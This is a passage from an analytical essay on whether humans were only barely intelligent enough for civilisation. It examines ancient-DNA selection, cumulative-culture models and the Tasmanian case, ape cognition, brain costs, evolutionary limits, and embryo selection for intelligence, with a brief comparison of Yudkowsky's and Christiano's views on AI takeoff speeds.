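The brain-growth column has the opposite problem, because it applies the average rate of the past 1.8 million years to a period in which brains had stopped growing. If we used the actual change in brain size over the past 300,000 years, the overshoot would be zero or slightly negative. Ability could still have risen through better wiring, but then we couldn't use brain growth to estimate how fast.

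A short burst of selection could matter more than a long period of slow change. If the intelligence score had risen at the ancient-DNA rate for 30,000 of the past 300,000 years, it would have gained 2.2 standard deviations. No one has enough DNA from that far back to tell whether this happened.

The timing argument therefore does not give a useful estimate of overshoot in human terms. Even if we knew when people crossed the threshold, the overshoot could be anywhere from a few hundredths of a standard deviation to several standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation is small compared with the growth of the brain since early *Homo*, which was nearly six standard deviations, but it separates an average person from someone who does better than 84 per cent of the population.

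### Selection after the first farms

The ancient DNA gives the timing argument little support. If the intelligence score tracks ability, West Eurasians were still becoming more intelligent when civilisation began. We would expect that if humans had only just reached the threshold, but selection could also favour intelligence in a species far above it.

The trend also weakens the argument's premise that people had no time to evolve much further. At the average rate, the score rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between the first farms in south-west Asia and the first cities in Mesopotamia, and by roughly another 0.3 before the trend faded. If the score tracks ability, people in the region today exceed the threshold for building cities by at least the later increase, since the first city-builders managed without it. They could exceed it by much more, because the first city-builders may have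 been well above the minimum.

Cities may still have needed the earlier increase of 0.4. To test this, researchers could look for similar increases before the first cities in China, Mexico and the Andes. Finding them would not prove it, because farming itself may have caused the selection. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immunity and metabolism became stronger in the Bronze Age, which they think may reflect new diets, larger populations and life among farm animals. If village life also favoured the variants in the intelligence score, their spread cannot explain why civilisation began, because it was a result of civilisation.

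## Was the threshold one of individual intelligence or of shared culture?

The first city-builders used ploughs, pottery, woven cloth and stored grain, and none of them could have invented all of these alone. They relied on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations. If civilisation needs a large stock of such knowledge, the civilisation threshold applies at least partly to groups rather than individual minds.

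### When knowledge grows and when it shrinks

Each generation has to learn what the previous one knew, and most learners end up worse than the best teacher. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled what happens next. A population has N people with different levels of a skill, such as making fishing nets, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled of them. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a lucky mistake or a good experiment occasionally makes a learner better than the teacher. In each generation, the average skill changes by

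−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The best of N people is on average β × ln N above the average person, so that is what learners gain by copying the best. Imperfect copying costs them α − 0.577β on average. This is slightly less than α because a few very good copies pull the average up. Skill grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

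In Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9*, a simpler skill has α = 7, a complex one has α = 9, and β is 1 for both. The loss from copying is then 6.4 for the simpler skill and 8.4 for the complex one.

| Learners | Gain from copying the best | Change in simpler skill | Change in complex skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.5 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

A population needs about 616 learners to keep improving at the simpler skill and about 4,550 to keep improving at the complex one. If it shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000, it keeps getting better at the simpler skill but gradually loses the complex one, although nobody has become less intelligent.

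In this model, skill rises or falls forever, which is unrealistic. Mesoudi suggests making α increase as the skill improves, because advanced techniques are harder to copy. A population would then improve until its losses equaled its gains. A larger population, or one that learned more accurately, would stop at a higher level.

### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. People had walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, and lacked the nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs that people used on the mainland.

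The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at around the same time. Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same innate abilities, and attributes the losses to each Tasmanian having fewer people to learn from.

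Henrich argues that a cold coast does not explain the Tasmanians' simple tools, because people in Tierra del Fuego lived on a colder coast and had bows, seal nets and sewn clothing. Making one of the Fuegians' bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

In *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues dispute most of the Tasmanian evidence. They found that the contrast with the mainland came from comparing the Tasmanians' tools with a rough total for several mainland peoples combined. They instead used systematic counts, which cover only tools for getting food.

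| People | Tools | Parts in those tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the normal range. That is fair for the number of tools, but the number of parts supports Henrich more than they acknowledge. The two mainland peoples, the Pitapita and the Arrernte, had about three to four times as many parts as the Tasmanians. The other two peoples, the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt, lived on islands, as the Tasmanians did. With only five peoples, the link between living on an island and having fewer parts could be a coincidence.

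Their point about bone tools is stronger. The only bone tools that Tasmanians definitely stopped making were simple points, made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to make bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. In Henrich's model, a population that becomes too small loses its most difficult skills first, so a lack of teachers cannot explain why people gave up bone points but kept canoes. They may have stopped needing the points.

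The evidence about fish is also uncertain. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, although Henrich objects that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. Andersson and Read (2016) suggest that fishing was not worth the effort on an island with plenty of seals and shellfish. Tasmania is therefore a weak example of a small population losing complex skills.

### Did larger populations start modern behaviour?

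Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, extended Henrich's model to explain when art, ornaments and more advanced tools appeared. In their version, people first learn from a parent and may then copy someone more skilled. They live in 100 groups, and some move between them. In the simulation, skill reached a higher level in regions where groups were closer together or people moved further. Adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference, so contact between groups mattered more than the total population.

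To test this, Powell and colleagues used genetic estimates of past population sizes. They took the density of Europe's population 45,000 years ago, when the full set of these behaviours appeared there, and calculated when other regions reached the same density. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it about 101,000 years ago, not long before signs of modern behaviour appeared there around 90,000 years ago. The Middle East and North Africa reached it about 40,000 years ago, which also fits reasonably well.

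Other regions fit badly. Southern Asia reached the critical density about 52,000 years ago, over 20,000 years before the first archaeological evidence of these behaviours there. Many of the African innovations disappeared between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, but the genetic estimates show no fall in population then. Powell and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that their estimates may have missed temporary declines. The critical density is also very uncertain, because the estimate for Europe's effective population, 2,905, has a 95 per cent interval from about 280 to 16,000.

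Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that newer genetic estimates give different mismatches between population size and culture. On these estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when modern behaviour appeared there, and Europe's was unusually low. Vaesen and colleagues also object that the models only work if people tend to copy the most skilled or successful person. If children learn only from their parents, or people copy whatever most others do, a larger population has no advantage.

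Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people learn in more than one way. Children usually learn from their parents first, then copy someone else if that person is clearly more successful. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, learn from great hunters as well as from their families. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. Under its assumptions, this slows both gains and losses but does not change the number of learners needed for a skill to grow.

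Comparisons of living or recent societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Two of them, both of food producers, found that population size mattered. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. The other six studies found no such effect. Most of these instead linked complex tools to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food.

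All six negative studies looked at hunter-gatherers, who are the better comparison for people before farming. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used the number of people in each group, whereas the models depend on how many people share information, sometimes across several neighbouring groups. But Collard and colleagues note that the two studies that supported the models used much the same measure. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that risk and population size could both matter. Risk gives people a reason to make complex tools, while the number of learners limits what they can maintain.

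At most, the evidence shows that complex skills may survive only when enough people are in contact with each other. It does not show that population size determined when modern behaviour began.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the counting problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. In one experiment that Derex and Mesoudi describe, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools, less likely to let them deteriorate, and more likely to keep several kinds in use. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, that found an advantage for larger groups.

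*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports the opposite for paper planes. Planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one earlier participant's plane, but did not improve when there were two or four to learn from, perhaps because more examples overloaded people's memory. But people working without any examples improved about as much as those with one, so the experiment may mostly have measured what people could work out for themselves. That makes it a poor test of how groups develop techniques that no individual could invent.

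Too much contact can also slow innovation. People can innovate by refining one technique or by combining techniques that different groups developed separately. If everyone can see everyone else's work, they tend to settle on the same solution and have fewer ideas to combine. In another experiment that Derex and Mesoudi describe, well-connected groups innovated more slowly than partly connected ones for this reason. Groups with too little contact lose techniques more easily, so the models they review predict the fastest progress at intermediate levels of contact.

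Scattered foragers might therefore have been able to sustain complex culture. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) simulates camps in central Africa over the past 120,000 years. The simulated camps could keep useful techniques through periods of poor climate if they adopted them from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them.

### Are people mainly better at learning from each other?

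A species needs more than a large population to accumulate culture, and chimpanzees have never accumulated it on anything like the human scale. One explanation is that humans are better at reasoning of every kind. Another is that they are especially good at learning from each other, and that this made the rest possible.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks involved learning a solution by watching someone, understanding gestures and working out what another person was trying to do.

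On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about 35 per cent. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children usually copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

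Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and other primatologists objected that the test was unfair to the apes. The experimenters were human, so the children learned from their own species while the apes had to learn from another. The children also had a parent nearby, and the apes were separated from the experimenter by a barrier. General discomfort would not explain the apes' lower social scores, since they did well on the physical tasks. But the experimenter's species matters most when the task is to understand or copy the experimenter, so it could have lowered the apes' social scores in particular.

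Part of the gap could also come from upbringing rather than innate ability. The children had grown up in homes where adults pointed at things, named them and showed how to use them, and apes raised in sanctuaries had much less of this. The tests also fail to separate some species that one would expect to score differently. Ravens matched apes, and in a 2012 study by Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues, baboons and macaques did nearly as well as apes.

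The children's age also limits the conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children because children that young have had little time to absorb their culture, but many of the chimpanzees were much closer to adulthood. A child who matches a chimpanzee at physical reasoning at two and a half will be far ahead at ten, and that lead could come from learning from others, further brain growth, or both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small children learn from people much more readily than apes do, but not that this is humans' only innate advantage.

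### Ways of life without new brains

The philosopher Kim Sterelny and the archaeologist Peter Hiscock argue that human ways of life gradually came to depend less on individual ability. In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (2025), they test this on the Middle Stone Age of Africa, from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago. During this period people began to shape stone cores so that they could strike off flakes of a planned form. They also regularly attached stone points to handles, heated stone to make it easier to work, and used pigments and ornaments.

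Many archaeologists have taken these changes as signs of a new kind of mind. Sterelny and Hiscock give two reasons to doubt this. Earlier humans had already used some of the basic techniques, including prepared cores and handles, though rarely. And many later innovations appeared in one region, lasted thousands of years and then disappeared. At one site in southern Africa, for example, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, after which their tools became similar to those at other sites in the area. If a technique had required a newly evolved brain, people with that brain should have been able to keep using it.

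Sterelny and Hiscock argue that early innovations were rare because a technique is hard to use and pass on when few people know it. Making the tool takes a lot of time, children rarely get to practise, and a few deaths can wipe out the skill. Once the technique becomes common, people find easier ways to do it and children can learn by playing with spare tools. New techniques also lead to others. For example, someone who has seen a knife with a handle knows that tools can have handles, and can use the same glue for another tool.

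They also reject the idea that culture could accumulate only after humans evolved a special ability to imitate. Learning to track animals takes years of practice and help from experts, but it does not involve copying a fixed set of movements. Even toolmakers can't simply repeat movements, because every stone has a different shape and breaks differently. Sterelny and Hiscock therefore deny that a mental threshold separates species with cumulative culture from species without it. This is compatible with Henrich's model, which has a different threshold for each skill.

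They make a better case that new brains were unnecessary than that brains stayed the same. They accept that humans of 800,000 years ago almost certainly had skills the earliest toolmakers lacked, and that changes in the brain may have helped Middle Stone Age people to innovate. They claim that social and environmental changes are enough to explain the evidence. But a small improvement in learning could also have produced the same tools, because people who copy more accurately can preserve more techniques.

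### The human brain as a large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared the human brain with other brains by counting neurons. Her method dissolves brain tissue into a liquid but leaves the cell nuclei intact, so researchers can count the nuclei in a small sample and estimate the total. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including roughly 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

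In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to the brain's mass. In rodents, neurons become larger and more spread out as brains grow, so a rodent with the human count of 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. The human cortex has around two or three times as many neurons as the great ape cortex, which she estimates has between 6 and 9 billion.

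Neuron counts also help explain why elephants, with brains about three times as heavy as ours, are not much smarter than people. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

Heidi Mortensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. They estimated this from thin slices of brain, a different method from Herculano-Houzel's. She expects whales to have far fewer neurons, based on the brains of related hoofed animals. If the high count is right, having more cortical neurons than people is not enough for civilisation. Whales may connect or use their neurons differently, or they may be clever enough but lack hands and fire.

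A brain can also fit the primate pattern in its number of neurons and still be wired differently. Herculano-Houzel's results make it unlikely that humans needed to evolve an exceptional number of neurons for their size, but they do not rule out important changes in how those neurons work together.

### The short step from ape to human

Human ancestors went from ape-sized brains to modern ones in a few million years, and their descendants have walked on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that modest improvements to a brain can have very large effects. If each gain in ability had required much more evolution than the last, progress should have slowed long before humans. He therefore expects that further improvements to a mind, including an artificial one, could also have large effects.

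In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the inference. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, build technology or accumulate culture, so those abilities stayed far below what a slightly different ape brain could have achieved. Once human ancestors began to benefit from culture, selection started to favour the abilities that culture required, and many easy improvements were available. Christiano expects smoother progress when someone aims at a goal from the start, as AI developers do when they train systems to be useful.

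For example, a company that has bred horses only for their colour could make them much faster within a few generations by selecting for speed. That gain would be poor evidence of how quickly a company that had always bred racehorses could make its horses faster.

Christiano's explanation is plausible, but it weakens only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Both accept that a fairly small biological change led to an enormous change in what a species could do, but they disagree about whether engineers should expect similar jumps. Christiano's answer depends on developers already aiming at the abilities that matter most. If they have overlooked an important ability, much as natural selection left one undeveloped in apes, improving it could still bring a sudden gain.

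Cumulative culture complicates the evidence for both of them. In Henrich's model, apes that learned so inaccurately that α was 30 when β was 1 would become more skilled only if about six trillion of them could learn from each other. With α at 9, about 4,550 people would be enough. The value of α for apes is invented, but the comparison shows why a moderate improvement in learning can turn steady loss into steady growth. After that, each generation starts with more knowledge than the last, even if brains stop changing.

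The gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer therefore includes thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge as well as the difference between their brains. A person raised without that knowledge would be a better comparison for judging what the change in brains achieved, but would also lack language and would not have developed normally. We cannot cleanly separate the effects of better brains from those of accumulated knowledge, so we cannot infer directly from human achievements how much a better brain helps.

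### What the threshold then tells us about individuals

Suppose farming requires a set of skills with α = 9 and β = 1, so a population needs about 4,550 learners. If a change in the brain reduced α to 8, about 1,670 would be enough. A population of 2,000 could therefore start farming if its members became slightly better learners, or if growth or contact with neighbours raised the number of people sharing what they knew to 4,600. Archaeologists would find the same first farms in both cases.

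The timing argument works only if the threshold was one of individual intelligence and farming followed soon after a change in individual minds. If the threshold was one of shared culture, people may have been clever enough to farm long before they did.

A group threshold also fits the fact that separate populations began farming within a few thousand years of each other. A warmer and more stable climate could have supported more people in many places at once, which would have increased contact and made it easier to keep new skills. But the studies of hunter-gatherers found no clear effect of population size, so this explanation needs better evidence that contact increased before farming began.

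The same ambiguity applies to the last interglacial, when nobody farmed. Techniques would have appeared and disappeared in much the same way whether groups were too small to keep them or people were slightly worse at learning.

Even if the first farming groups had only just enough shared knowledge to cross the threshold, groups today have far more. The timing argument relies on culture changing too fast for people's genes to keep up, but that same speed allowed groups to move far beyond the threshold. Writing reduced the amount of knowledge lost in copying, and the number of people who can learn from each other grew from thousands to billions. A modern research team can solve problems that no early farming village could have, whether or not its members were born cleverer than the villagers.

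## Why did evolution not make humans cleverer?

Human brains stopped getting larger about 300,000 years ago, long before farming began. Human intelligence may have reached a ceiling that no brain can pass. It may have settled at the level where the disadvantages of a better brain would have outweighed the benefits. Or it may still have been rising slowly when civilisation interrupted the process. A ceiling would leave little room for greater intelligence, at least in minds built like human ones, while the other two explanations would leave more.

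### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not have made humans as clever as they are. He argued in 1870 that natural selection gives a species only what it needs, and that foragers needed a brain only slightly better than an ape's. Yet he judged their brains "very little inferior" to a philosopher's, although their way of life did not require science, law or chess. Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

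Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that human intelligence could evolve without a guide because foraging takes more intelligence than Wallace thought. Plants and animals need many generations to evolve poisons, armour or speed, but people can work out a way round these defences in an afternoon. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, for example, recognise an occupied armadillo burrow by the insects at its entrance. They fan smoke into it, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and listen at the ground for the animal. After several failed attempts at digging, one hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig.

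Pinker also argues that people reuse ideas that evolved for thinking about objects and forces. In English, a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a traffic light goes from green to red. Children extend the pattern on their own, as when one asked for "any reading behind the dinner". The logic carries over too. Money that Michael has given to Lisa is no longer his, just as a ball that has moved across a room is no longer where it was. Pinker thinks people can build science by combining such ideas, though not easily. In most times and places, people have counted exactly only up to two.

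If he is right, abstract reasoning is a by-product that natural selection never directly improved, so people are unlikely to be close to the best possible at mathematics. Wallace's observation also counts against the view that humans were barely clever enough for civilisation, since foragers could learn things their ancestors had never needed. However, it takes less ability to learn calculus or copy a plough than to invent them.

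### What a better brain costs

According to *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Weight for weight, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. In newborns, the brain uses 60 per cent of the body's energy.

Suppose a mutation made the brain 10 per cent larger. An adult's brain uses roughly 20 watts, so the extra tissue would use about 2 watts, or 40 kilocalories a day, less than half a banana provides. A newborn would need about 6 per cent more energy in total. Its head would be about 3 per cent wider, and would have to pass through a birth canal that is narrow because people walk upright.

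In return, the mutation might add 5 or 6 IQ points. A ten per cent increase in brain size is about one standard deviation, and brain size correlates with test scores at 0.33 according to Bostrom and Sandberg, or 0.4 according to a later figure. This estimate assumes that larger brains cause the whole correlation, which probably overstates the gain.

Forty kilocalories a day seems like little energy for that gain. The disadvantages at birth and in infancy may have mattered more, or a few extra IQ points may have brought foragers few extra children. Either way, a balance of advantages and disadvantages explains 300,000 years without brain growth better than an interrupted rise in intelligence does, although the brain's wiring could still have been improving.

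A brain that relies on learning also takes a long time to make up for the food it uses. Pinker cites data showing that male hunter-gatherers produce less food than they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and holds up until about 45. A longer childhood would give people more time to learn, but others would have to feed them for longer, and more people would die before having children.

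Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Many of the brain's long-distance nerve fibres carry signals at around 10 metres a second or less. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long and 30 milliseconds to cross one twice as long. Thicker fibres are faster, but an insulated fibre has to be roughly twice as thick to carry signals twice as fast, which gives it four times the cross-section. To keep the crossing time at 15 milliseconds in the larger brain, a fibre would have to be both twice as fast and twice as long, so it would take up roughly eight times the space.

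A brain twice as large in every direction has eight times the volume, so it has room for eight times as many neurons. But each of these faster fibres also takes up eight times the volume, so the larger brain could hold only as many of them as the smaller brain had fibres. It must therefore have either slower signals or fewer long-distance connections per neuron. This makes each increase in size less useful, but it does not set a definite maximum.

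### Trade-offs within the mind

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that improving one ability can also make another worse. They were writing about drugs that are supposed to improve attention or memory, and they asked why people have not already evolved a small chemical change in the brain if that change is enough to improve memory.

Part of their answer is that more of an ability is not always better, even for a single task. Suppose that someone picking berries has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's berries after t minutes, and that the next bush is five minutes' walk away. They do best by leaving each bush after about 2.9 minutes, which yields 0.104 bushes' worth of berries a minute. Leaving after one minute yields only 0.075, and staying for ten yields 0.067. A drug that makes people concentrate for longer would help someone who leaves after one minute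 and harm anyone who already leaves at the right time.

Experiments with real drugs have found this pattern. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped weaker performers on a word-association task but made stronger ones do worse.

Hills and Hertwig also describe trade-offs between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii was poor at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different to him. If evolution has already found the best balance between two abilities, any gain in one will be smaller than the loss in the other.

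That argument works only if evolution has reached the best balance and that balance still suits the way people live. Like the case for specialists, it also assumes that resources are fixed, so one ability can improve only if the other gets worse. But a change that made all neurons more reliable could improve both.

The positive correlations between mental tests are consistent with the argument, because minds could face strict trade-offs and still differ in their overall resources. Similarly, people with large houses tend to have expensive cars because some people have more money than others, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Hills and Hertwig consider a mind that is better at everything extremely unlikely. Their case is good for a drug that adjusts an existing brain, but much weaker for a mind that has more resources to begin with.

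### When evolution's result can be improved

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the same question into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone proposing to improve a human trait should explain why the improvement has not already evolved. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of explanation: conditions have changed, people want something other than more descendants, or evolution could not have produced the change.

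Faster brain growth in the womb or in infancy would have been dangerous when food was scarce and nobody could perform a caesarean section. It could be beneficial now, because many people have plenty of food and good hospitals. The demands on the mind have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little use for numbers above five or ten, and writing is only about 5,500 years old. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematics and reading, perhaps at the expense of the sense of smell or direction. A drug that replaced sleep would be harder to justify, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

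An improvement could also be justified because people value things other than having more descendants. Being better at mathematics might make someone's life go better, or help other people, without leading to more children. But Bostrom and Sandberg still want to know why it would have reduced the number of descendants. If nobody can think of a reason, the improvement may have a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

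Evolution could not make some improvements. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal could have evolved silicon chips. Evolution also cannot plan ahead, so a harmful intermediate stage can block an improvement. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so it cannot safely shrink away over many generations.

Other improvements may not have had enough time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent reproductive advantage takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. That is most of the history of *Homo sapiens*. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 2,300 years. Mutations that raise intelligence but barely affect how many children people have could therefore still be rare, however useful they are to the people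 who have them.

Anyone good at inventing evolutionary explanations can easily pass the test. As Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge, passing it removes one reason for doubt but does not show that the improvement will work. The test is more useful for identifying obstacles that apply only to evolution. For example, larger heads make childbirth harder, but this does not limit how much memory a designer can add to a machine.

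### Did culture stop the climb?

Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that natural selection cannot produce minds much cleverer than ours on any planet. He points out that wildebeest graze in herds of tens of thousands, while baboons usually live in groups of no more than a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. His explanation is that cleverer animals are better at cheating each other, which breaks up large groups and keeps intelligence low.

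Miles thinks humans escaped this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas. Culture could then hold together groups of thousands or millions. But once culture rather than genes determined how groups worked, he argues, natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped rising. He expects the same to happen to every intelligent species, and concludes that aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

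This resembles the timing argument's premise that culture changed too fast for genes to keep up, but Miles treats the delay as a permanent stop. Natural selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have. Culture can change which differences matter and can create new selection. For example, gene variants that let adults digest milk spread within the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, after people began to keep dairy animals. Bostrom and colleagues report that about 35 per cent of the world's adults can now digest milk.

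Miles offers no genetic evidence that selection on intelligence stopped. The ancient DNA from western Eurasia suggests that it continued, because the polygenic score for intelligence kept rising for thousands of years after farming began. Bostrom and colleagues also cite two variants in brain-development genes that appeared about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago and then spread. These variants are poor evidence against Miles, because later studies found that people who carry them do not score higher on intelligence tests.

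A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. Culture can slow or reverse selection for intelligence, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. But this effect varies between societies, so it gives no reason to expect every species to stop at the same level. The figure of 100 is also uninformative, because the average IQ is 100 by definition.

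Even if Miles were right about natural selection, his limit would not apply to designed minds. Engineers can keep improving a machine without natural selection, and people could also choose embryos for their genes.

### How much variation is left?

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks selective breeding could raise human intelligence enormously, which would mean that humans have not reached a genetic ceiling. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that about 10,000 gene variants account for most of the inherited differences in intelligence, and that the rarer version of each usually lowers it slightly.

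In one of Hsu's examples, the rarer, harmful version has a frequency of 10 per cent at each of the 10,000 places. The average person then has 1,000 harmful versions, with a standard deviation of about 30. Someone with none would be about 33 standard deviations above the average. Hsu's headline figure of 100 comes from a simpler calculation that ignores how rare the harmful versions are. Even 33 is far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu places at about 6. The chance that a random person has none of the harmful versions is 0.9^10,000, or about one in 10^458, so it isn't surprising that no such person has ever lived.

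The estimate of 10,000 variants is shaky. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a difference of one standard deviation in intelligence went with about 40 differences in DNA, but random error in the data was equivalent to 50 to 100 differences. However, the result does not depend heavily on the estimate. With 2,500 variants, the best possible genome would still be about 17 standard deviations above the average.

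It matters much more whether the effects of the variants keep adding up. Hsu argues that they do among people alive today, partly because harmful variants are rare, so two that affect each other seldom occur in the same person. But the effects might not keep adding up in a person with none of these variants, whose genome would be unlike any that researchers have studied. Removing the first hundred might raise intelligence far more than removing the last hundred. Some variants that lower intelligence may also protect against disease or have other benefits, so removing them all could make people ill.

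Hsu replies with examples from breeding. Over more than 100 generations, researchers bred one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. The two now differ by about 32 standard deviations of the original population, though neither has moved that far from where it started. Hsu also points out that wild hens lay about one egg a month and domestic hens nearly one a day.

Hens also show how such progress can end. An egg takes about a day to form, so a hen can't lay several a day however many helpful genetic variants it has. Modern laying hens also often have brittle bones, because so much calcium goes into their eggshells. Selection took hens far beyond their wild ancestors before it reached such limits, and intelligence may have similar limits that nobody has reached.

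Hsu's calculation is therefore a poor guide to how clever a person could become, especially since an IQ 33 standard deviations above the average has no definite meaning. It is better evidence against a ceiling at the present human level. Even a quarter of that figure, about 8 standard deviations, would be further above the average than von Neumann was. The genetic variants also fit a balance between selection and mutation, in which selection slowly removes harmful ones while mutation adds more.

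### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could exploit a small part of this variation by choosing among their embryos. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average, according to a table reproduced in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

The calculation assumes that the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that a test could measure them perfectly. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, and the best of 100 would gain about 19 points.

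Real polygenic scores are far from perfect. If a score accounts for a share v of the variation in test results, the average gain from choosing among ten embryos is roughly

1.54 × 15 × √(v/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and the division by 2 accounts for siblings having only about half as much genetic variation between them as unrelated people do. Shulman and Bostrom's figure corresponds to v = 0.5. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* finds that common variants could account for about a third of the variation, which limits the gain to about 9 points. A score that accounted for 5 per cent of the variation would give less than 4 points.

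*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports a gain of about 6 points from embryo selection in a simulation of 100,000 families. It also notes that one person's results on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average, so parents couldn't tell from a single test whether the selection had worked. But these errors mostly cancel out in a large group, so an average gain of 6 points would still be noticeable across a population.

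Even 6 points may be an overestimate. A polygenic score may predict test results partly because of the homes that parents provide, which embryos of the same couple would share. If the home accounted for half of the link, the gain would fall by half. Family studies can separate the effect of the home from that of the genes.

These objections limit what one couple can achieve in one generation, but they don't show that the variation is missing. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists could turn stem cells from embryos into sperm and eggs. Laboratories could then choose the best embryos, breed from them within about six months, and repeat the process without waiting for children to grow up.

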